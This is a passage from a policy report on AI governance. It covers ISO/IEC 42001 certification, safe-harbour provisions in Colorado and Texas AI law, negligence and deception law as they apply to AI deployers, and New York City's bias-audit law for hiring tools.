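The best available estimate of how many organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is weak. NovelVista, a training company, reports about 350 worldwide by mid-2026, attributes the estimate to "industry compilations", and says that ISO keeps no official count. ISO does run a yearly survey of certificates, but the 2024 results reproduced by Global STD (2025) cover 16 standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them.

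The registers do not settle the question either. In *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025), the administrator of IAF CertSearch, a global database, credits its growth to a rule that certifiers must upload their certificates. But Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not apply the rule and warns that uploading data may be unlawful (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). Users also cannot list all the certificates from one certifier in the database. Tesseract Academy searched 9,278 records from the public register of UKAS, the British accreditation body, and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, although the certifier BSI had announced nine months earlier that UKAS had accredited it for that standard.

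Even if the true number were several times higher, it would be small compared with the 96,709 certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) and 1,474,118 for quality (ISO 9001) in the 2024 survey. Mesopartner points out that important certifiers take part only in some years, so those totals are also approximate. A slow start is normal, too. Japan's information-security scheme began with 144 certified organisations and now has 8,470.

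The standard has also influenced many organisations that are not certified. Most of those that named it as an influence in the Stanford survey have presumably borrowed from it without an audit.

### Do management-system standards reduce harm?

No published study seems to have tested whether organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 cause less harm than others. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposed method for scoring AI risks, cites two studies of organisations in logistics and clinics that adopted the standard. The studies report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust, but a company's reputation can improve even if it harms just as many people.

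The evidence on older standards is better, because researchers have had decades to compare certified workplaces with others. The main difficulty is separating the effect of certification from selection, the tendency of better firms to seek certification. Suppose certified factories have 4 injuries a year per 100 workers and other factories have 6. If the certified factories had a rate of 4.5 before certification, they improved by only 0.5, so it would be wrong to credit certification with the whole difference of 2. If the other factories improved from 6.2 to 6 over the same period, at most 0.3 can be attributed to certification, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

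*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, 2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution, some of them certified to ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after Potoski and Prakash allowed for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record and modelled its decision to seek certification. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so this is evidence that a standard without limits can still change results. That evidence depends on the model having captured why cleaner factories seek certification.

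In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel matched California companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The adopters were also more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. The study thus found clearer benefits for the companies than for their workers' safety, perhaps because ISO 9001 is about the quality of products.

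OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, seems to have done more. Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel studied it in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), combining certifiers' records with American government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. This is probably the most encouraging result for ISO/IEC 42001, since OHSAS 18001 also specified how companies should manage a risk but not how much of it they should accept.

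An average can hide large differences between certified firms. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann, 2011) examined American facilities certified to ISO 14001. Some used the standard in their daily work, while others did little more than they needed to get the certificate. The facilities that implemented it well performed better environmentally. All of them had passed an audit, so the audits had not screened out those that implemented the standard poorly.

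More recently, EVS's *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026) reported preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada, which compared countries over more than two decades. A 1% rise in ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output. If that relation held for large changes, doubling the number would correspond to a fall of about 9%. But countries that acquire many certificates may also be replacing coal or moving from heavy industry to services. Organisations that publish standards also have an interest in the result.

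These findings may not carry over to AI. American employers must record serious injuries, and large polluters must report to a regulator. Those records gave researchers data to count and let managers see whether the new system was working. A bank does not have to report how many accounts its software wrongly freezes. The factories were also subject to legal limits on pollution and to safety inspections throughout. The studies therefore measure what certification adds to regulation, whereas many deployers of AI would use certification in place of regulation.

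### The company chooses and pays its auditor

A company that wants a certificate asks certifiers for quotations and picks one. If the auditor is strict, the company can move to another certifier next time, and the first one loses several years of fees. The market for AI certification is "becoming crowded", according to Linda Moon, a BSI director quoted in BSI's announcement of its British accreditation.

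The rules are meant to limit the conflict of interest that arises because the audited company pays the certifier, but they do not remove it. According to NABCB's checklist, a certifier must examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. It also must not certify any management system on which it has recently advised, and the recognised interval is two years. Accreditation bodies can withdraw their approval, and if a certifier became known for selling certificates, those certificates would be worth little.

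An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests how much that can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes how the researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Auditors working under the new arrangement reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

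The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. The auditors in Gujarat also measured against a legal limit, which an auditor at Birch does not have. Still, a deployer could copy parts of the arrangement without waiting for ISO to change its rules. It could let its largest customer choose the certifier, agree a fee that does not depend on the result, and pay a second firm to repeat a few of the checks.

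## Colorado and Texas: voluntary frameworks as a legal defence

A state can give a voluntary framework legal weight by passing a law with penalties and shielding companies from some of them if they followed the framework. Lawyers call this a safe harbour. Colorado and Texas wrote one into their AI laws. Colorado replaced its law before enforcing it, and no court seems to have ruled on the Texas defence yet.

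### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or help to make, important decisions about people in fields such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Deployers would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination, whether intended or not. They would also have had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could have been exempt from some of these duties.

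A deployer's risk programme had to be reasonable in light of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, allowing for the deployer's size and the kind of system. A deployer that met all its duties, including this one, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption.

The frameworks also formed part of a defence for deployers that had broken the act. A deployer had to have discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise be "in compliance with" a recognised framework. The drafters joined NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and" here, although they had used "or" for the risk programme, so a deployer relying on those two documents would apparently have needed to comply with both. The defence applied only in actions brought by the attorney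 general, so it would not have helped an employer sued by a rejected applicant under ordinary discrimination law.

Compliance would have been hard to define, because both frameworks let the organisation using them set its own tolerance. If a lender's model had wrongly turned down twice as many good applicants from one ethnic group as from another, and the lender's documented tolerance had allowed this, the attorney general would have had to argue that the tolerance itself was unreasonable. The act contained no figure to help the court decide.

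Deployers' duties under the Colorado AI Act were due to begin on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed them to 30 June. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the act would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views, violating the right to free speech. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, objecting that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some measures meant to increase diversity.

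A federal magistrate judge paused enforcement on 27 April. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted a joint request from the two sides, so it did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the pause would protect companies until two weeks after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the act.

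### The replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk programme, the impact assessments and all mention of NIST and ISO. Deployers must instead tell people that they use automated technology to influence an important decision, and explain any adverse outcome within 30 days. On request, they must let the person correct wrong data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", have a trained reviewer reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the result and must not default to the software's recommendation.

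Under the new act, compliance is no defence to a claim under any other law. The notices could also make those other laws easier to use. A rejected job applicant will now learn that software ranked them, and can bring a discrimination claim. The act also voids contract terms that make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination. Colorado no longer requires deployers to prevent discrimination in advance, but it has made them more likely to be caught if they discriminate.

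Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. Legislators budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the first year of enforcement. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw writes for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. At the public hearing on 26 October, the privacy group EPIC asked for stronger rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit may delay the new act too.

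### The Texas defence

Texas's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires much less of deployers. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* mainly forbids people to build or use AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as discriminating unlawfully or encouraging someone to harm themselves. Showing that a system disadvantages one group is not enough by itself to prove intent. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with more for each day a violation continues. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

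A defendant escapes liability under the safe harbour if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" feedback, testing, following guidelines from state agencies, or "an internal review process". Internal review counts only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". This protection is narrower than lawyers often suggest when they summarise it as covering any company that follows the profile.

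Law firms disagree about the fourth route. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats the framework as a condition attached to a company's own review. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* describes substantial compliance as enough by itself. The first reading fits the grammar better, because "discovers a violation through" needs to be completed by a method of discovery, and following a framework is not one. If a court agrees, this clause will not protect a company that follows the profile perfectly but learns of a violation only when the attorney general writes to it.

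| | Colorado's 2024 act | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination covered | Intended or unintended | Intended only |
| Is a framework necessary for the defence? | Always | Only if an internal review found the violation |
| Must the company have cured the violation? | Yes, as part of the defence | The defence does not mention a cure, though the company gets 60 days for one before any lawsuit |
| Numerical limit on harm | None | None |

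The Texas defence is odd because the main offences require intent, so a company has to discover something that somebody in it presumably already knew. The clause makes most sense for large organisations, where head office might find that a regional manager had set up a hiring tool to screen out older applicants. Taken literally, it would protect the company even if head office then left the tool running, though a court might well refuse to read it that way.

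*Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that nobody had sued under the act by early June 2026. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that when Texas sued OpenAI in October, it used its older law on deceptive trade practices. That law is easier to use because, as Driscoll explains, it requires less proof than the AI act's test of intent. The AI act's safe harbour covers only lawsuits under that act, so following the profile does not protect a company from a deception claim.

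The defence may get its first test under Texas's new attorney general, Nathan Johnson, who won the office in November (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). He and the incoming governor have promised more regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

### What courts do without a safe harbour

In most places, no statute specifies how much weight a court should give to an organisation's compliance with NIST's framework. In a negligence claim, industry custom is evidence of the standard of care, but it is not conclusive.

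The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. Other tugs in the area had heard a radio weather warning and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner pointed out that hardly any tug company supplied receivers. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because a suitable receiver was cheap and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

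Matching competitors' safety limits may not protect a deployer in court, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a court can require a cheap safeguard that almost nobody uses. Reuel and colleagues found that the average large company had fully implemented only about a third of the AI safeguards relevant to its risks. If industry custom decided the legal standard, that average would become the standard, and every company that cut back would lower it for the rest.

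Fifteen years later, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand suggested a way to decide which precautions a reasonable organisation takes. Let *B* be the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss it would cause. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a landlord with 5,000 flats uses a model to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. The model could mark a message about headaches and a faulty boiler as routine, and a family could suffer carbon monoxide poisoning. If the chance of this is 2% a year and the average loss is $3 million, the expected loss is $60,000 a year. (All the figures are invented.) The landlord is considering two safeguards. A word filter that sends any message mentioning boilers, gas or alarms to a member of staff costs $2,000 a year and cuts the risk to 1%. Paying someone to read every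 routine message the same day costs $25,000 a year and cuts the risk to 0.5%, with or without the filter.

A safeguard that only reduces a risk should be compared with the part of the loss it prevents:

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Expected loss prevented each year |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | $2,000 | (2% − 1%) × $3 million = $30,000 |
| Reader alone | $25,000 | (2% − 0.5%) × $3 million = $45,000 |
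| Reader added to the filter | $25,000 | (1% − 0.5%) × $3 million = $15,000 |

A landlord with neither safeguard is negligent. A landlord that has installed the filter can refuse to hire the reader, because the reader would cost $25,000 and bring a benefit of only $15,000. The British ALARP test is stricter. Under the rule of thumb that HSE records for low risks to the public, the landlord should accept costs of up to twice the benefit, or $30,000, and so should also hire the reader.

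The formula is more useful for clarifying the argument than for deciding cases. Few American judges give it to juries, which are usually told only to consider what a reasonable person would have done. The inputs are also uncertain. If the true risk were twice as high, the reader would prevent $30,000 of expected loss even with the filter in place, and refusing would be negligent. Poisonings are too rare for the landlord to estimate the risk from past records, and a jury will estimate it after seeing a poisoned family.

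NIST's framework can help either side in such a case. The landlord can use its documents to show that it mapped the risk and tested the model. The tenants' lawyer can use the same documents to show that the landlord knew about the danger, worked out what the reader would cost and decided against the expense. A company that wrote nothing down to avoid this would have no evidence that it had taken care.

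### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

American negligence law mostly deals with physical harm, and courts often refuse claims for purely financial loss. Both the United States and Canada make an exception for negligent misrepresentation, where someone loses money by relying on a careless statement. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia applied this exception to a chatbot.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Air Canada's policy, on a page linked in the chatbot's answer, did not allow applications after travel. The airline refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took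 this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected the argument, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. That reasoning makes it harder for a retailer to deal with its chatbot's errors by advising customers to read the refund terms, though a prominent warning beside each answer might carry more weight than a link did in this case.

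The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had given it no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A deployer with a stated error limit, weekly samples and a record of stopping the system when it breached the limit could at least have argued that it took care. It might still have lost, because a 1% error rate does not help a customer who received a wrong answer. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a reason for deployers to budget for compensating customers their chatbots mislead, however low the error rate.

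### When a published limit becomes a promise

The ban on deceptive claims covers published safety limits. Its main American enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

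The FTC has long used this power to hold companies to policies that no law required them to adopt. In 1998 it acted against GeoCities, a web-hosting company that, according to the FTC, had shared members' personal information without permission after promising not to. The same reasoning would apply to a retailer that promised to take its chatbot offline within 15 minutes of any dangerous advice and then left it running over a weekend. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, and the company risks large penalties if it breaks the order. State laws can be harsher, and Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI.

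In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported that the agency had then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (October 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A subpoena seeks evidence and does not mean that either company broke the law. But an investigator would need records of incidents and safeguards to compare a company's public statements with its practice. The FTC can make that comparison without an AI statute or its own view of how safe a model should be.

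One objection is that companies have a reason to make vague promises under deception law. A company that advertises "no more than 2% wrong answers" has broken its promise if 3% are wrong, but there is almost nothing in "a deep commitment to safety" that anyone could disprove. Courts often treat such phrases as puffery, meaning general boasting that no reasonable customer relies on.

The case of Pieces Technologies partly supports the objection. The company sells software that summarises hospital patients' records, and had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. To show that with 95% confidence, it would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The Texas attorney general alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong, and Pieces, which denied wrongdoing, settled in 2024. It would have been much harder to bring a case against the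 words "highly accurate". But as Driscoll describes the settlement, Pieces had to disclose its accuracy measures and the method behind them clearly, so the attorney general did not push the company towards vagueness.

Vague promises may also be legally riskier than they look. The lawsuits by Texas and the Florida Attorney General against OpenAI rely partly on the overall impression that ChatGPT was safe. No court has decided these cases yet, but if the states win, general reassurances will become riskier. A company that promises nothing can still be sued for negligence, and the FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones.

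A careful deployer can also word a precise promise so that keeping it is within its control. For example, a deployer that cannot guarantee an error rate below 2% can still promise to read 400 of its chatbot's conversations a week, publish how many the chatbot got wrong and switch it off if the number exceeds eight. The objection is still right that saying nothing is safer for a deployer than making a precise promise, unless customers ask for one or a law requires it. Colorado's 2024 act would have required most deployers to describe on their websites how they managed the risk of discrimination. A false description could then have been grounds for a deception claim, but the replacement act dropped the requirement.

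Deception law can punish decoupling when staff ignore a published policy, but it does little to stop a company from openly announcing a looser limit and then keeping to it.

### Do safe harbours raise practice or reward paperwork?

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it makes companies less afraid to test their systems. An employer that checks its hiring software for discrimination creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court, so its lawyers may advise against testing. Colorado's 2024 act and the Texas act both reduce this fear by protecting companies that find violations themselves. Colorado's version was better designed because a company also had to fix what it found. However, neither act protects the employer from a lawsuit by the applicant, which may be what the lawyers fear most.

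The main argument against safe harbours is that companies will do only what the defence requires. A framework that sets no safety limit makes this easy, because a court can check whether a risk register exists far more easily than whether the risks in it were acceptable.

Several American states have had safe harbours in cybersecurity law for years. Ohio's took effect in November 2018. It gives a company sued in tort over a data breach a defence if the company created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity or the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021, although Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. Courts seem to have rarely tested these defences. Many breach cases settle or fail for other reasons before a judge would examine the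 company's security programme. There also seems to be no convincing study of whether companies in these states suffer fewer breaches, so eight years of experience in Ohio cannot settle the question for AI.

Limited evidence from an older form of legal protection is discouraging. Many states excuse companies from telling customers about a breach if the lost data was encrypted, which gives companies a reason to buy encryption software. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker's study of American hospitals, *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), found no fall in publicised data losses where hospitals used encryption. Losses from insiders' fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password, and Miller and Tucker stress that it works only with careful management. However, their study covers only one technical safeguard, while Ohio's law demands a wider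 security programme.

Lauren Edelman and colleagues, in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), analysed more than 1,000 federal court opinions on workplace discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over that period to accept an employer's anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. If judges did this when no statute told them to, they will probably do it more readily when a statute names the document to look for.

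Injuries fell after workplaces were certified to OHSAS 18001, which is more encouraging, but safe harbours would probably achieve less. Those workplaces adopted the standard without any promise of immunity, while a safe harbour also attracts companies that mainly want the legal protection. These companies have the least reason to change how they work. The Texas act does not require an outside audit, so the company alone judges whether it "substantially complies" unless the attorney general investigates.

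## Hiring tools in New York City: a required audit with no pass mark

New York City requires employers to test automated hiring tools for bias and publish the results, but it sets no limit on how much bias is allowed. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and enforcement began in July 2023. Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further by requiring deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

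### What the law requires

The law applies to software that uses machine learning or statistics to score, rank or recommend candidates for a job or promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must have an independent auditor's report less than a year old and publish a summary on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. They can ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

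The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rule, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

Suppose two department stores use the same software to score applicants. One bases 60% of its decision on the score and 40% on an interview, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally and never lets the score overrule the interviewer. Because the score does not outweigh the interview, this store needs no audit, even if the software is biased. It decides for itself whether it needs an audit and does not have to tell anyone.

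### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the overall median instead.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. A selection method has an adverse impact if it puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended it. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer broke the law. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating the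 city's law.

The ratio alone does not show whether a gap could be due to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore combine it with a standard significance test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. If the tool treated the groups alike, *z* would reach 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. An invented hotel chain shows how much the number of applicants matters:

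| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chain | 200 of 400 | 76 of 200 | 0.76 | 2.8 |
| One hotel | 50 of 100 | 19 of 50 | 0.76 | 1.4 |

The ratio is below 0.8 in both rows, but only the chain has enough applicants to make chance an unlikely explanation.

Some groups in real audits are much smaller. In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American women, giving a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. Even if the tool were equally likely to select anyone, at the white men's rate of 52%, the ratio for a group of 17 would fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in four.

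A pass mark of 0.8 would therefore fail many fair tools. Failing a tool only if the difference between groups was also statistically significant would fix that, but employers with few applicants would then almost never fail. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group under 2% of the data, which avoids some misleading numbers but gives the smallest groups the least protection.

Employers can also rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool. Pooling makes the samples larger but can hide what happens at a single employer. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications, made between 2018 and 2022, that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined positions separately, they found adverse impact on Black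 applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions they could test, after correcting for false positives from running so many tests.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Some of these low ratios will be due to chance, because a full audit contains 23 ratios and several may describe very small groups.

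A ratio above 0.8 is not very reassuring either, because 83% of the audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest each ratio could be if all of the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

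Employers without enough data of their own may use test data in the audit. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results contained no information about the tool. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, although the law sets no pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

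### How many employers published one

The best evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). In October and November 2023, the researchers had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

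| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of employment, such as warehouse work. Audits may also have been less common than the sample suggests, because the researchers drew it from a list that included employers they already knew had published one. However, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

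Wright and colleagues found that only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8. This isn't directly comparable with the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found, because they counted whole audits rather than individual ratios. If 9 in 386 ratios are low and they are spread randomly across audits with 23 ratios each, about four in ten audits will contain at least one low ratio.

The published audits may still show better results than the unpublished ones. In a companion study, people who work for auditors said that many hiring tools breach the four-fifths rule, and several firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began searching, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

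Such employers may have had a financial reason, since a low ratio is evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the fines for publishing nothing. Wright and colleagues estimate that those fines would be at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city finds out.

### What a missing audit can mean

The study found no audit for 95% of the employers, but it cannot show that they all ignored the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence of compliance and cannot tell whether the law applied. They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit, including that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is out of scope, or has hidden a bad result.

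Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published audits, but nobody outside these companies knows how many used tools that fell under the law. If 30% used them, about 80 employers should have published an audit and fewer than one in five did. If the share was only 6%, nearly all of the 16 employers required to publish an audit did so.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The auditors' accounts of unpublished reports suggest that some employers knowingly broke the law. But 26 replies from 391 employers are too few to show how common each reason is, and a company breaking the law would have been unlikely to reply and admit it.

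Some of the claims to be out of scope are doubtful. Positions in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications on average, more than recruiters could feasibly read, and Bommasani and colleagues think an employer would probably reject, without further consideration, applicants the software did not recommend. An employer that works this way would struggle to argue that the score is one factor among several. But somebody would need to see the employer's internal records to prove its claim wrong.

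Renewals are just as hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but a 2024 successor for only 13. The other employers may have stopped auditing, stopped using the tool or changed their view of whether the law covered it. The researchers may also have missed some reports, since the city keeps no central collection and employers sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address.

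If an employer gives up its tool, applicants are not necessarily better off. Its recruiters may be more biased than the software was, and the law does not require anyone to publish impact ratios for recruiters.

### Enforcement by the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The call centre told one caller to complain to the employer instead, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

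The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. The department had taken the companies' names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All 32 had published audits, which is part of what the law requires, so the department had not checked any employer that had published nothing.

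The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because it had hardly looked for evidence, and applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know exists. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to search for violators when nobody had complained, or to investigate why it received so few complaints.

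Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. These changes will most affect employers that have published nothing if Levine also reverses the decision not to look for them.

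The federal government is withdrawing support for the measures that the city's audits depend on. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, apparently including the four-fifths rule. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* reported in July 2026 that the EEOC also wanted to stop collecting employers' yearly reports on the make-up of their workforces. Local Law 144 takes its racial and sex categories from those reports, so the city might have to write its own definitions.

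### Drift through scope

This case best fits one sign of drift, a narrower scope. The law sets no limit on bias that an employer could loosen, but an employer can avoid the audit by deciding that its tool counts for slightly less in the final decision. The city also revised the definition of a hiring tool in December 2022, while writing its rule, "to ensure greater focus", although the final version widened the part that defines machine learning. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition. None of this proves that employers' practice has drifted, because nobody knows how many tools the law should have covered when it took effect.

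Local Law 144 gives companies a reason to argue that their software does not count as a hiring tool, because being covered brings costs and possible lawsuits. Without a law, a company could stop testing its software and would not need to make that argument. But the law has also produced more than a hundred audits for researchers to examine, and the commissioner can subpoena the records that would show why an employer has not published one.

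The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it considers the software out of scope, to explain why. This would make it easier to tell why audits are missing. Wright and colleagues would go further and apply the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Under that rule, both department stores would need an audit.

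## Hospitals: choosing and testing limits for prediction models

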